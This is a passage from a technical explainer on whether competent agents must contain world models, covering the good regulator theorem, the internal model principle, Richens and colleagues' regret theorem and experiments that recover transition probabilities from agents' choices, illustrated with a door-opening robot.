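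Competence at goals about observations doesn't always require full predictions either. Meng and colleagues consider an agent that must choose between two actions to bring an object as close as possible to a given point on a plane, with a penalty equal to the squared distance. For every target point, the agent can choose as well as its observations allow if it knows just three numbers. Two give the difference between the actions in the object's expected position, and the third gives the difference in its expected squared distance from a fixed origin. Adding the same amount of random scatter to both outcomes would leave all three numbers unchanged, so the agent's choices can't reveal how predictable the object's motion is. Nayebi's lottery questions do reveal the prediction itself, because they compare the outcome of a single course of action with a known probability instead of comparing two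 actions with each other.

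## Other theorems on whether competent agents need models

The idea that success requires a model is much older than Richens and colleagues' regret theorem. People cite theorems from cybernetics, control theory, decision theory and causal inference in support of this idea. These theorems rest on different assumptions and different definitions of "model", so they don't all support the same conclusion.

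### The good regulator theorem

In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, Conant and Ashby (1970) wanted to prove that a regulator has to model what it regulates. A regulator is a device or organism that keeps an outcome steady despite disturbances. They hoped the proof would give brain science a theoretical basis, since the brain regulates its owner's survival.

In Conant and Ashby's setting, a system is in one of several states, each with a fixed probability. The regulator responds to the state, possibly at random, and the state and response together determine the outcome. A regulator is optimal if it minimises the outcome's entropy, a measure of unpredictability. Conant and Ashby prove that the simplest optimal regulator always responds to the same state in the same way. They call this a model because "the regulator's actions are merely the system's actions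 as seen through a mapping".

*A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2024) uses the standard illustration, a thermostat that responds to the outside temperature. Suppose the room's temperature depends on the weather and the thermostat's setting as follows.

| Weather | Heat | Off | Cool |
|---|---|---|---|
| cold | 20° | 10° | 0° |
| mild | 30° | 20° | 10° |
| hot | 40° | 30° | 20° |

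A thermostat that heats in cold weather, switches off in mild weather and cools in hot weather keeps the room at 20°, so the entropy of the room's temperature is zero. Suppose instead that it tosses a coin in cold weather to choose between "heat" and "off". If all three kinds of weather are equally common, the room is at 20° five days in six and at 10° one day in six, and the entropy is 0.65 bits.

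Shifting probability from a rarer outcome to a more common one lowers the entropy of the outcomes, so in any given state an optimal regulator never mixes responses that lead to different outcomes. It may still mix responses that lead to the same outcome, such as by choosing randomly between a gas heater and an electric one. Conant and Ashby accept that such a regulator is optimal without being a model, but they consider it unnecessarily complex. Removing the random choice leaves one response per state.

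The proof therefore shows that random variation doesn't help a regulator, but not that the regulator contains much information about what it regulates. The thermostat's rule would be the same whether cold weather came once a year or every other day. The responses don't even have to differ between states. Suppose the thermostat also has a "full power" setting that brings the room to 40° in any weather. If the thermostat always uses this setting, the room temperature has zero entropy too, so the thermostat is an optimal regulator and its constant response counts as a model of the weather.

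Richens and colleagues make the same objection, that a constant policy satisfies the theorem. Their own theorem rules out such policies because the best first action changes when the observer changes the goal. For example, a door robot that started every bet on ten presses by pressing would nearly always lose the bet at k = 0.

### Wentworth's repair

Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, also criticises Conant and Ashby's proof for letting the regulator see the system's state directly. The regulator then has nothing to reconstruct, and one that copied its input to its output would count as a model.

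Wentworth first gives the regulator an observation instead of the state, and measures success by expected utility instead of entropy. The simplest optimal regulator's response then depends only on the posterior, the probability of each state given the observation. But this proves only that the regulator behaves as if it calculates the posterior, since it could instead look up its response to each observation in a table. The January 2025 post *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* extends the theorem to partly random outcomes.

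To prove that the regulator itself contains a model, Wentworth gives it a memory. The regulator makes an observation and stores something about it. It then receives a second piece of information, which determines its task, and has to respond using only its memory and this new information. Wentworth sets four conditions:

- The regulator's decisions maximise expected utility.
- The information arrives in two stages, so the regulator has to store something from the first.
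- The regulator stores as little as it can without making worse decisions.
- The tasks are varied enough that, whenever two observations lead to different posteriors, the best decision differs on at least one task.

Under these conditions, the memory contains exactly the posterior, in some encoding.

The robot that bet on a single press could forget the lamp's colour because the press worked 90 per cent of the time after green and 60 per cent after red, so success was the better bet either way. Suppose it may also have to choose between betting on success and taking a lottery ticket with a 75 per cent chance of winning. It should then bet on success after green and take the ticket after red, so it must remember the colour. If tickets with every chance of winning can come up, then whenever two chances of success differ, the best decision will differ for some ticket. If both colours led to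 the same chance of success, the best decision on every task would be the same for both, so remembering the colour would waste memory.

The requirement to store as little as possible only ensures that the memory contains nothing beyond the posterior. A robot that recorded everything it saw would violate this requirement, but an observer could still work out the posterior from the recording. Nayebi's no-aliasing theorem uses a similar argument without the requirement, and assumes low average regret instead of optimal decisions.

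Wentworth's model represents the system's state, and knowing the state alone isn't enough to predict what an action will do. But we could treat the transition table as the unknown state, the agent's training as the observation and the goal as the second piece of information. Wentworth's result then resembles the regret theorem, since in both cases the agent has to retain whatever some later goal might require.

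The two theorems still differ in what the agent must know. Wentworth's regulator makes the best decisions that its observations allow, so a robot that has never seen the door can be optimal while storing nothing about it. The regret theorem compares the robot with the best possible agent at the actual door, so the same robot would violate the regret bound.

### The internal model principle

Control engineers have a stricter result, the internal model principle, which Francis and Wonham proved for linear systems in 1976. As *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) summarises it, under suitable hypotheses a controller can perfectly cancel a given class of disturbances only if it contains a dynamical copy of the process that generates them.

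Suppose a draught cools a room by 1° an hour, and a controller adds half a degree of heat an hour for every degree that the room is below its target. The room settles 2° below the target, where the heating balances the draught. It can't settle at the target, because the controller would supply no heat there.

To hold the room exactly at the target, the controller must supply 1° an hour while its measured error is zero, so something inside it has to produce that output. A running total of past errors can do this, because the total stays constant while the error is zero. The draught is also constant, so the running total copies the process that generates the disturbance. If the draught rose and fell in a daily cycle, the controller would need an internal oscillator with the same period.

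This model represents the form of the disturbance but not its size, so the same controller would also cancel a draught of 2° an hour. It also doesn't represent how the room responds to heat. The principle requires a model only if regulation is exact, so an owner who can tolerate an error of 2° can do without the running total. The regret theorem, by contrast, guarantees a fairly accurate model even when the agent often fails, provided its goals are long enough.

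For nonlinear systems, *The Algorithmic Regulator* describes conditions under which an engineer can build a robust regulator that contains an internal model. This shows that a model is sufficient under those conditions, but not that it is necessary.

Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, argues that both this principle and the good regulator theorem define "internal model" so permissively that the term covers even systems that don't use one. In Thobani's view, neither result is therefore evidence that agents need an internal model. The objection seems stronger against the good regulator theorem, whose definition accepts a constant response. Under the internal model principle, the running total shares a property with the draught, and the controller needs that total to hold the room at its target. But the total is much less than a model that could predict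 the effects of different actions.

### Inferring beliefs and goals from behaviour

Decision theorists attribute models to agents differently, using representation theorems. Leonard Savage's 1954 theorem, for example, shows that if an agent's ranking of all its available actions obeys certain axioms of rational choice, the agent behaves as if it were maximising expected utility with a particular set of probabilities and a utility function.

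These probabilities describe the agent's beliefs, which may be false. If a robot consistently ranks its actions as though the door opener worked nine times in ten, Savage's theorem assigns it the belief p = 0.9, even if the true value is 0.3. Richens and colleagues add that we may be able to fit a world model and a utility function even to a policy of choosing at random. For example, we could interpret a robot that tosses a coin to choose between walking and pressing as believing that the two actions always have the same effects, which would make random choice optimal under any utility function. But that belief is false, and the robot doesn't need it to toss a coin.

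The regret theorem assumes success in the real environment instead of Savage's axioms, and it uses only the action the agent chooses for each goal, not a ranking of all actions. A robot that took p to be 0.9 could satisfy all the axioms but would violate the regret bound.

Inverse reinforcement learning recovers an agent's goal, while the regret theorem recovers its environment, and both require more than one of the agent's policies. If the robot walks to the door and presses the button, it may want to be in the room, or it may only want to press the button. Disconnecting the opener would help an observer tell which, because a robot that wants to be in the room would then have no reason to keep pressing. Richens and colleagues note that observers can fully determine a reward function only from the agent's optimal policies in several environments. Likewise, observers need the agent's policies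 for several goals to determine an environment.

An observer who knows neither the goal nor the environment can infer less from the robot's behaviour. If the robot walks away from the door, it may believe that the opener is broken, or it may not want to enter the room. The recovery procedure avoids this ambiguity because the observer sets the goals.

### Agents that adapt to changed environments

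Richens and Everitt (2024) proved a similar result about causal knowledge in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, a year before they and others proved the regret theorem. They kept the agent's objective fixed and changed its environment.

The environment is modelled as a causal Bayesian network, which consists of variables, arrows from causes to their direct effects, and the probability of each variable's values given its direct causes. The network predicts the effects of interventions. When someone sets a variable by hand, its usual causes stop influencing it, but the other variables still depend on their direct causes as before.

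The agent makes a single decision, possibly after observing some of the variables, and receives a utility that depends on the decision and the environment. The theorem assumes that the decision does not affect the environment, as when a doctor makes a diagnosis or a program labels an image. It also assumes that the best policy depends on how likely each state of the environment is, since otherwise the agent could ignore the environment.

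The environment then shifts. A shift may fix a variable at a chosen value, transform it by a rule that doesn't depend on the other variables, such as swapping "on" and "off", or apply a mixture of such changes, each with a known probability. The agent knows what the shift is but gets no practice in the new environment. Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have received a certain treatment. To assess their risks without trial and error, the doctor has to know how the treatment affects diseases and how diseases cause symptoms.

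Their first theorem is that, for almost all such environments, an agent's optimal policies under all these shifts determine the causal network of all the variables that influence the utility. "Almost all" excludes finely balanced cases, such as one where a variable changes the spread of an outcome but not its average, and so never affects the best decision.

### Finding a cause from the agent's decisions

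The proof again works by finding the point at which the agent changes its choice. Suppose the door opener's battery is charged one time in four. A lamp is meant to show green when the battery is charged and red when it is flat, and it is right nine times in ten. The robot sees neither the battery nor the lamp and has to bet on whether the battery is charged. It receives a utility of 1 if it is right and 0 if wrong.

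An observer wants to know c, the chance that the battery is charged if someone fixes the lamp at green.

1. Ask how the robot would bet if someone fixed the lamp at green. An optimal robot bets on "flat", because painting a lamp doesn't charge a battery.
2. Find an intervention that reverses the bet. If someone charges the battery, the robot bets on "charged".
3. Mix the two. With probability q someone fixes the lamp, and otherwise someone charges the battery. The robot knows q but not which of the two happened.
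4. Raise q from 0 until the robot switches from "charged" to "flat".

In the mixture, the battery is charged with probability 1 − q(1 − c). The robot switches when this equals one half, which happens at q = 2/3, so c = 0.25. Repeating the procedure with the lamp fixed at red gives 0.25 again, so the lamp does not influence the battery.

Richens and Everitt extend this to any number of variables by working backwards from the utility, identifying its direct causes, then the causes of those causes, and so on. To find the direct causes of one variable, the observer changes each of the other variables in turn while holding the rest fixed. A variable is a direct cause if changing it alone changes the first variable's probabilities.

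The network covers only variables that influence the utility. The lamp in the example doesn't, so the robot's bets show that the lamp doesn't affect the battery, but they don't show what affects the lamp. If the utility also depended on the lamp's colour, the same method would show that the lamp is green 90 per cent of the time when the battery is charged and 10 per cent when it is flat.

A second theorem covers agents that are nearly optimal. Regret here is the utility the agent loses relative to the best policy, and when regret is small, the error in the recovered probabilities grows in proportion to it. If the robot never randomises and its regret is at most 0.1, it may switch anywhere between q = 0.60 and q = 0.73, so the error in c is at most about 0.08. At a regret of 0.05, the error is at most about 0.04. An observer could miss a causal influence weaker than the error. In the regret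 theorem, longer goals reduce the error, but that isn't possible here because the agent makes only one decision.

Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximate causal model is enough to find policies with low regret under these shifts. The same model is enough for any other objective that depends on the same variables, so an agent that learned to pursue one objective in many environments could, in principle, have the information to pursue others.

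The assumption about competence is again very strong, because the agent has to cope with every mixture of changes to every variable, including variables it can't see. The assumption that decisions don't affect the environment seems less important. Richens and Everitt introduced it mainly to simplify the proofs, and *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) proves a similar result without it.

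The theorem also limits what training can achieve. If a robot's training data contain only paired readings of the battery and the lamp, they fit a lamp that controls the battery just as well as a battery that controls the lamp. No learning algorithm can guarantee the right response to a repainted lamp from those data alone. A guarantee would require either further assumptions or data from an environment where something has changed.

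### Why new goals require less knowledge than new environments

An agent that can handle any goal in a fixed environment doesn't need to know which of two simultaneous variables causes the other. Richens and colleagues show this with a state of two variables, X and Y, where X causes Y within the same time step.

In the door robot's world, let X be the battery and Y the lamp, both visible to the robot. Whenever the robot walks to the door, X and Y take new values with these probabilities.

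| | Lamp green | Lamp red |
|---|---|---|
| Battery charged | 0.225 | 0.025 |
| Battery flat | 0.075 | 0.675 |

These four numbers from the robot's transition table could arise in at least two ways. The battery may be charged 25 per cent of the time, with a lamp that shows its condition with 90 per cent accuracy. Or the lamp may turn green 30 per cent of the time and control the battery, which is charged 75 per cent of the time after green and about 4 per cent of the time after red.

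A robot that plans with the transition table can be optimal for every goal at any depth. Since the table is the same for both causal directions, the robot's policy can be the same too, and no observer could infer the causal direction from that policy.

Now suppose someone fixes the lamp at green, and the robot in the corridor has to bet on whether its first press at the door will work. As before, a press works nine times in ten if the battery is charged and one time in ten if it is flat.

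| Causal direction | Chance that the battery is charged | Chance that the press works | Best bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| battery causes lamp | 0.25 | 0.3 | failure |
| lamp causes battery | 0.75 | 0.7 | success |

A robot that assumes the wrong direction wins with probability 0.3 instead of the achievable 0.7, so its δ on this bet is 0.57. Knowing the direction matters for this bet, although it made no difference to any goal in the original environment. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals.

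This conclusion depends on what the robot can do and on when the variables change. If painting the lamp green were one of the robot's actions, the transition table would have to include its effect on the battery, which differs between the two cases. If the lamp responded one step after the battery, the table would also show which one causes the other, because a cause can't come after its effect. The gap concerns only relations between variables that change at the same time and that the agent's actions can't separate.

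### Effects of actions and counterfactuals

The computer scientist Judea Pearl divides questions about cause and effect into three levels. A world in which a battery controls the lamp illustrates the first two, association and intervention. The chance that the battery is charged is 0.75 when the lamp happens to be green, but 0.25 when someone fixes the lamp at green. The third level, counterfactuals, concerns what would have happened on a particular occasion if someone had acted differently.

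Nayebi proves two corollaries about the levels that the counting bets can reach. The first, about the effects of the agent's own actions, assumes that the transition probabilities describe, to within some error ε, what happens when someone sets the action from outside. This assumption could fail if something hidden influenced both the action and its result, such as an operator who charged the battery whenever he told the robot to press. If it holds, low average regret lets an observer recover the effects of actions with the same average error as before, plus ε.

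Even an observer who recovers every transition probability exactly cannot, in general, determine counterfactuals. Suppose a door has a left button and a right button, each of which works half the time, and a robot can press only one before the door resets. In one version of the door, both buttons work or neither does. In another, exactly one of them works each time. The transition probabilities are identical, so the robot can achieve any goal equally well without knowing which version it faces. But if it presses the left button and the door doesn't open, the right button would also have failed in the first version, whereas it would have worked in the second.

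Nayebi points out that answering such a question requires a model of the hidden randomness and how it links the outcomes of different actions. Environments without randomness are an exception, because the transition table gives the exact result of every action, including those the agent didn't take.

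## Implicit in the policy or explicitly represented

When someone claims that an agent has a world model, the claim can mean at least four different things. For the door robot and its 0.3 chance of getting into the room, they are:

- The policy determines the number. Someone who knew what the robot would do under every goal could work out 0.3.
- The robot's internal states encode the number. Someone who looked inside the robot as it ran could decode 0.3 from what they found.
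- The robot uses the number. Its choices depend on it, so altering the number inside the robot would alter what the robot does.
- A distinct component holds the number. Some part of the robot would return 0.3 in response to a query about pressing at the door.

The regret theorem proves that the policy determines the transition probabilities, but not that the robot uses them or that any component holds them. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that they have proved the existence of a model in the policy, "not its specific use", and they make no deeper claim about what the agent knows.

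A robot could record how often the opener had worked in a maintenance log and never read the log when choosing an action. A neural network could use that number in every choice without any distinct component holding it, because the number is spread over thousands of weights that also do other jobs. A planner with a stored transition table satisfies all four claims.

The theorem supports the claim about internal states only in a weak sense. Richens and colleagues argue that the activations of a capable agent (the values inside a neural network as it processes an input) must encode a world model, because the network computes its actions from them. This is true of the activations across all the test goals together, but the activations for a single goal only need to determine one choice. Suppose the robot with δ = 0.1 has to bet on either "at most 5 successes in a hundred presses" or "more than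 5", and it bets on more than 5. This choice shows only that p is at least about 0.055. The rest of the information is in how the network would respond to other goals, and so in its weights.

A researcher who tried to read p from the activations at one moment could therefore fail even if the theorem applied to the robot. Success would be weak evidence that the activations encode p, because p never changes in the robot's world, and a decoder that ignored the activations and always returned 0.3 would be right every time.

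### One policy cannot suit two different worlds

The theorem doesn't depend on anything inside the agent. Suppose two worlds differ only in the door opener, which works three times in ten in one and six times in ten in the other. A robot in the corridor has to bet on whether a hundred presses will bring at most 45 successes or more than 45. As before, it presses to bet on "at most 45" and walks to bet on "more than 45". The first bet wins more than 99 per cent of the time in the first world, and the second bet does in the second world. A robot with δ = 0.1 must therefore press in the first world and walk in the second, so no single policy meets the bound in both.

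The error bound makes this a general rule. The recovery procedure uses only the policy, so it returns the same estimate for a given policy in any world. If one policy met the regret bound in two worlds, that estimate would have to be close to the true probability in both, and the two probabilities could differ by at most the sum of the two errors. With n = 100 and δ = 0.1, the errors are at most 0.048 at p = 0.3 and 0.052 at p = 0.6. These add up to 0.1, but the probabilities differ by 0.3, so no single policy can meet the regret bound in both worlds.

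The same policy can suit different worlds if they are similar enough. On the hundred-press bets about the door, a robot that switches at 30 satisfies δ = 0.1 for any p between about 0.293 and 0.309, so its answers to those bets determine p only to within that range. Longer bets would narrow the range. The myopic robot is the extreme case because its list of best actions can be the same for doors with very different values of p.

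### Learning the world and matching it

Richens and colleagues conclude that a general agent "must have learned" a model of its environment. The two-worlds argument shows that the agent's policy must match its environment, but not how it came to match. The policy could have come from training, or from an engineer who had measured the opener and typed in the answers.

The robot could also be right by luck, but how plausible that is depends on how it works. At p = 0.3 and δ = 0.1, the bound forces the robot's choice in all hundred bets with k from 0 to 99. A robot that settled each answer in advance by tossing a coin would get them all right about once in 10³⁰ attempts. But if a factory gave the robot a single guess at p, picked at random between 0 and 1, and a program that worked out the bets from it, the robot would get them all right whenever the guess fell between about 0.296 and 0.306,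 which happens about one time in a hundred. In an environment with 2,000 transition probabilities, lucky guesses are no longer a serious possibility. It is then reasonable to conclude that a trained network "must have learned" the probabilities, as long as nobody built that knowledge in.

The match also matters when an observer interprets the policy. *How much information does an optimal policy contain about its environment?* gives the example of a mouse that always chews through yellow boxes and ignores blue ones. Observers can infer that the cheese is in the yellow boxes, but only if they already know that the mouse always finds it. Likewise, they can infer the true p from a robot that switches at 30 only if they know that the robot meets the regret bound. A robot that gave the same answers at a door with p = 0.6 would not meet the bound.

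Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Information-theoretic analysis of world models in optimal reward maximizers*, include this knowledge in their definition of information. The 3 bits in the door robot's policy are available only to an observer who knows that the policy is optimal. In their explainer, they accept that information in an agent's actions must have some internal counterpart, but add that this is far from showing that the counterpart has the structure of anything we might call a world model.

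### A robot that looks up its answers

One objection to calling an implicit model a model is that a list of answers would also qualify. Suppose the door robot always starts in the corridor and stores a first action for each of the 100 hundred-press bets about each of its 18 transitions. The list has 1,800 one-bit entries, or 225 bytes. After its first move, the robot ignores the list and alternates between walking and pressing in each state. It is optimal on all these bets because only the first move requires any knowledge.

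An observer can recover the robot's whole transition table from the list. The entries about getting through the door are 30 walks followed by 70 presses, and dividing the number of walks by 100 gives 0.3.

Nevertheless, the list predicts nothing by itself. No part of the robot returns 0.3, let alone the 0.51 chance of getting in at least once in two presses. Nor can the robot use the information for a new purpose. Suppose that its goal is

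⟨next be at the door; next be in the room⟩.

The best achievable chance of success is 0.3. The list has no entry for this goal, so the robot falls back on alternating. Because it begins with walking in each state, it walks to the door and then walks away again, so its chance of success is zero.

Richens and colleagues can reply that they claim only that learning such a policy is informationally equivalent to learning an accurate world model. The recovery procedure turns the policy into a model, and planning turns the model into a policy. On this reading, the list is not a counterexample, because it contains the same information as a world model. Lu and colleagues write of an agent's "implied predictions". The term fits the list well, because an observer can derive predictions from it even though the robot makes none.

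Equivalence in this sense is weaker than having the model available. The product of two large primes determines both primes, but a person who has memorised the product may be unable to name either. Decoding the list is much easier than factorising, since a binary search finds the switching point in seven questions, but this robot contains nothing that does the decoding.

This weakens one of the consequences that Richens and colleagues draw. They suggest that an agent trained on simple tasks may acquire an implicit model, which could "in principle" support tasks it never trained on. The list shows why that qualification is needed. Its 225 bytes contain enough information to plan for any goal in the robot's world, but the robot has no planner. *Behavior versus structure* makes the same distinction for agents in general. Agent-like behaviour on some inputs need not extend to others unless agent-like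 structure produces it.

### Whether a list could be long enough

The list works because it covers only the goals that the proof uses. The theorem as stated assumes competence on every goal up to some depth, and even at depth 3 the number of goals in the door robot's tiny world has more than two million digits. No physical memory could hold an entry for each. *What environment properties select agents for world modeling* argues similarly that an infinite table of responses is imaginable, but that limited memory rules it out in practice.

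So a real agent that met the full assumption would have to calculate most of its answers. This is reason to expect some structure inside it, though not necessarily a model that it consults. For example, the rule "walk if k is less than 0.3n, otherwise press" gets nearly all the counting bets about the door right, at any length, using the number 0.3 but without simulating any presses.

*Robust Finite Policies are Nontrivially Structured* tries to turn the argument from limited memory into a theorem, using a framework partly inspired by the work of Richens and colleagues. It measures a policy's robustness by how its performance grows as the environment gets bigger. A lookup table has finitely many entries, so its performance should eventually stop improving. The post represents policies as finite automata, which are machines with a fixed number of internal states. It derives an upper limit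 on the robustness of a class of "unstructured" policies and shows that the automata of policies above this limit share a structural feature.

A shared feature is much less than a world model. *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* describes the structure that researchers hope to infer as a process that works out how the world behaves and uses the result to select actions. *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* quotes a theorem they would like to have, under which a system that steers distant parts of the world into a small set of states very probably has an internal world model and a search process. Such a theorem would establish that agents use their models, which the regret theorem doesn't. Nobody had proved it when that post appeared in 2022.

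### What the questions supply

The observer phrases every question in a language that already has terms for the states and actions. A critic could therefore suspect that the observer supplies part of the model and then attributes it to the agent.

The suspicion is correct about the vocabulary, which comes from the observer. The robot might track the average number of presses per success, 3.33, instead of the chance of success, and it might divide the corridor into ten zones. The procedure would still return the same table with three states, because the observer's goals mention only three, so the table can't show how the robot itself divides up the world.

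The probabilities, however, come from the agent's answers, since the observer asks the same hundred questions at a door with p = 0.3 as at one with p = 0.6. Richens and colleagues contrast their procedure with training a decoder on labelled examples, which can leave it unclear whether the model is in the agent, the decoder or both.

The theorem treats the policy as a rule that covers all possible goals, but a working robot may never be given a goal such as a bet about a hundred presses. In that case, much of the model consists of how the robot would respond to inputs it never gets.

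*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) raises this issue about the earlier theorems in general. Those theorems treat an agent as a mapping from a known task or environment to a policy, and obtain the model by querying the mapping with different inputs. The paper removes that input, so the agent sees only its own trajectory and any information about the world must be in its memory. The paper then studies what that memory has to preserve. What an agent retains from experience is closer to the ordinary idea of knowledge than how it would respond to other goals. But an agent can hold information in memory without having a component that returns predictions.

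### The agent's own model

Richens and colleagues describe a variant of the theorem in which the real environment plays no part. Let M be the agent's own model of the world, whether or not it is accurate. The variant assumes that, for every goal in the set,

chance of success according to M ≥ (1 − δ) × best achievable chance according to M.

The proof carries over unchanged, and the recovery procedure returns the transition probabilities in M, with the same error bound. For example, the robot that believes the faulty opener works 45 per cent of the time switches its bet at 45 successes in a hundred presses, so the procedure returns 0.45. If δ is 0.1, the variant guarantees that this estimate is within 0.052 of the robot's belief. The original theorem does not apply to this robot, because the robot's mistaken bets violate the regret bound at the real door.

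An observer who had measured the opener could compare the two figures to find out what the robot was wrong about. The variant also requires less of the agent than Savage's axioms do and allows for imperfect planning.

Richens and colleagues acknowledge that the variant amounts to assuming that the agent has a world model and acts in a way that is highly consistent with it. Identifying the model this way therefore does not show that the agent had to have one.

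An observer can at least check whether the agent's behaviour fits any model. Suppose a robot has the right value, p = 0.3, but a fault in its planner adds 15 to every switching point. With a hundred presses it switches at 45, as if p were 0.45. With a thousand presses it switches at 315, as if p were 0.315. For δ = 0.1 no single value of p fits both switching points, so the assumption that some model fits the robot's behaviour fails. An observer who asked only about a hundred presses would have mistaken the planning fault for a false belief.

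Passing the check doesn't prove that the agent believes anything. A robot with a stored list of 45 walks followed by 55 presses is also consistent with p = 0.45 on those bets. The term "subjective model" therefore overstates what the procedure recovers, which is a model that would make sense of the agent's choices, whether or not the agent used it to make them.

### "No model-free path to general agents"

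Richens and colleagues conclude that there is "no model-free path to general agents", or to "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) on their conference poster. Taken literally, the slogan goes beyond the proof. "Model-free" usually describes a training method that doesn't include a predictor, and the theorem makes no assumption about training. If a model-free method produced a robot that met the regret bound, the theorem would still apply, and the robot's policy would determine the transition table. Under the slogan, they conclude more carefully that the agent must have learned an implicit world model.

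The theorem rules out a competent agent that lacks the information. This removes one motive for model-free training, the hope of avoiding the difficulty of learning how the world works. Suppose the robot can learn about the opener only by pressing during training. Estimating p = 0.3 with a standard error of 0.05 takes about 84 presses. A model-free learner can't generally manage with fewer, because anyone could run the recovery procedure on its finished policy and get an equally good estimate. Richens and colleagues infer that training a general agent is at least as hard as learning an accurate model, and possibly much harder.

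They also say that the result motivates architectures with an explicit model, but this inference is weaker. If an agent has to acquire the information anyway, it may make sense to learn it directly and gain the ability to plan with it. But the theorem doesn't compare how much data or computation the two approaches need, and running an explicit model at decision time takes computation. The poster also states that capability can't exceed the ability to understand and simulate the world. This limit holds for the information an agent contains but not for its ability to simulate, since the robot with the stored list is optimal on 1,800 goals and can't simulate anything.

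Richens and colleagues say their result gives a strong justification to theories in psychology and neuroscience that assume world models, a claim that also needs care. Many of these theories hold that the brain uses its model to perceive or act, and the theorem doesn't show that an agent uses its model. The result fits better with a remark they quote from the neuroscientist Karl Friston, that an agent doesn't have a model of its world but is one.

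The paper appeared in the July 2025 conference proceedings as *General agents need world models*, and a later version replaces "need" with "contain". "Need" is accurate if it means that no agent can meet the bound without the information, but it could also suggest that agents consult a model when they act. "Contain" avoids that suggestion, but readers may take it to mean that some part of the agent stores the model, when the proof shows only that the policy determines the model.

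## Experiments on extracting or finding world models in agents

Researchers have looked for world models in agents in two ways. Some query an agent and compute transition probabilities from its responses, as in the proofs. Others examine a neural network's activations to find out what they represent and whether the network's behaviour depends on them.

### Questioning agents that plan with a model

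Richens and colleagues tested their procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Each action could lead to at most five different states, so the agent had to navigate to the state where a bet took place.

Richens and colleagues trained ten agents at each of eleven random-walk lengths, from 500 to 10,000 steps. Each agent estimated a table of transition probabilities from its walk and planned with it. They queried the agents with Algorithm 2, which has them bet on either a run of successes or a run of failures and uses only their choices. Even a perfect agent almost never completes such runs, so regret on these goals has to be calculated from probabilities rather than measured in trials.

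This was the mean error of the recovered transition probabilities, for a selection of walk lengths and goal depths.

| Steps of training | Depth 10 | Depth 50 | Depth 100 | Depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.156 | 0.155 |
| 1,000 | 0.137 | 0.108 | 0.106 | 0.104 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.074 | 0.072 |
| 5,000 | 0.082 | 0.048 | 0.046 | 0.044 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.032 | 0.031 |

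Deeper goals reduce the error at first, because longer bets distinguish finer differences in p. Beyond a depth of about 50 the error hardly changes, because the procedure is already returning the agent's own table almost exactly and the remaining error is in that table.

The size of the remaining error fits this explanation. A walk of 10,000 steps gives about 100 observations for each of the 100 combinations of state and action. If an action has five equally likely outcomes, the probability of each can be estimated from 100 observations with an average error of about 0.03. A walk of 500 steps gives only about five observations per combination, which raises the average error to about 0.13, and some combinations may never come up.

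Richens and colleagues describe their error figures as averages over every combination of state, action and outcome. This seems unlikely for the agents with the least training. At least 15 of the 20 outcomes of each action are impossible, so an average error of 0.155 over all 20 would require the recovered probabilities for a typical action to add up to more than 2, when the true ones add up to 1. The figures probably cover only outcomes that can occur. The average probability of these outcomes is at least 0.2, so an error of 0.031 means a fairly accurate model, while 0.155 means a very poor one.

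Richens and colleagues also report that the error shrinks as 1/√n, where n is goal depth. This trend comes from comparing different agents and doesn't appear within any row of the table, where the error levels off. For each agent, they estimated the greatest depth at which its average regret stayed at or below 0.04, and found that the error was smaller for agents that could handle deeper goals. The theorem's bound shrinks at the same rate, but it applies to the worst case for a single agent, while the experiment compares averages across agents.

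Every group of agents failed some goals completely at every depth tested, so none satisfied a regret bound with δ below 1. The theorem therefore guaranteed nothing about them, but the procedure recovered good tables from the better-trained agents. A small error in the table can cause such a failure. Suppose an outcome has a chance of 0.05 but never occurred during an agent's training, so the agent takes it to be impossible. Given a choice between aiming for one success and aiming for 300 failures in a row, the agent chooses the failures, which have a chance of about two in ten million. Its δ on that goal is practically 1, although its estimate is off by only 0.05.

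All the agents in the experiment were model-based, which greatly limits its value as evidence about the original dispute. Each agent had an explicit table and made its bets by comparing the chances that the table implied, so the procedure was bound to recover the table, apart from rounding. The experiment shows that extraction works, even when an agent's model is imperfect, but it can't show that training without a predictor produces a world model.

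Lu and colleagues later queried ten agents of the same kind, planners in a world with 20 states and 5 actions, usually trained on 4,000 random steps. They used a filter to divide the recovered transitions into certified and uncertified. As bets got longer, the error fell for certified transitions but stayed high for uncertified ones.

The filter itself largely guarantees this result, because it certifies a transition only if the true probability, which the experimenters supply, lies within the range that the agent's answers imply. Suppose the door opener has p = 0.3, and each bet has a hundred trials and δ = 0.1. If a robot's table lists 0.31, its answers imply a value between 0.285 and 0.340, so the filter certifies the transition. If the table lists 0.36, the range is 0.333 to 0.391, and the filter rejects the transition. Longer bets narrow the range, so only more accurate estimates pass.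 The filter can find the parts of an environment that an agent knows well, but the low error of the certified transitions isn't independent evidence that competence requires a model.

Lu and colleagues tested whether the certified transitions mattered for behaviour in a maze with 625 states. They placed a key and a door at certified transitions, and a pen and paper at transitions that had failed the test. The agent planned near-optimal routes to the key and the door, but often got stuck in loops on the way to the pen and paper. This result links an accurate table to successful planning, though only on two tasks, and again for an agent built to plan.

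### Extracting a model from model-free agents

Many model-free agents learn Q-values. An action's Q-value in a given state is the total reward the agent expects from taking that action and then following its policy, with later rewards counting for less. In *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026), Letcher, Fellows and colleagues, including Richens, ask when these values contain a model of the environment.

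The Bellman equation relates Q-values to transition probabilities. An action's Q-value is the average, over the possible next states, of the reward for arriving plus the discounted value of continuing from there. Reinforcement learning normally uses this equation to find the Q-values that fit an environment. Letcher and colleagues' method, P-learning, keeps the agent's Q-values fixed and adjusts a candidate model until the equation holds as nearly as possible.

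For example, suppose the door robot receives a reward of 1 whenever it enters the room, and each step of delay reduces the value of a reward by 10 per cent. If the robot acts optimally, a press that gets it into the room is worth 2.02, including later rewards, and a press that leaves it in the corridor is worth 1.13. The Q-value of pressing is 1.40, which is 30 per cent of the way from 1.13 to 2.02, so p must be 0.3.

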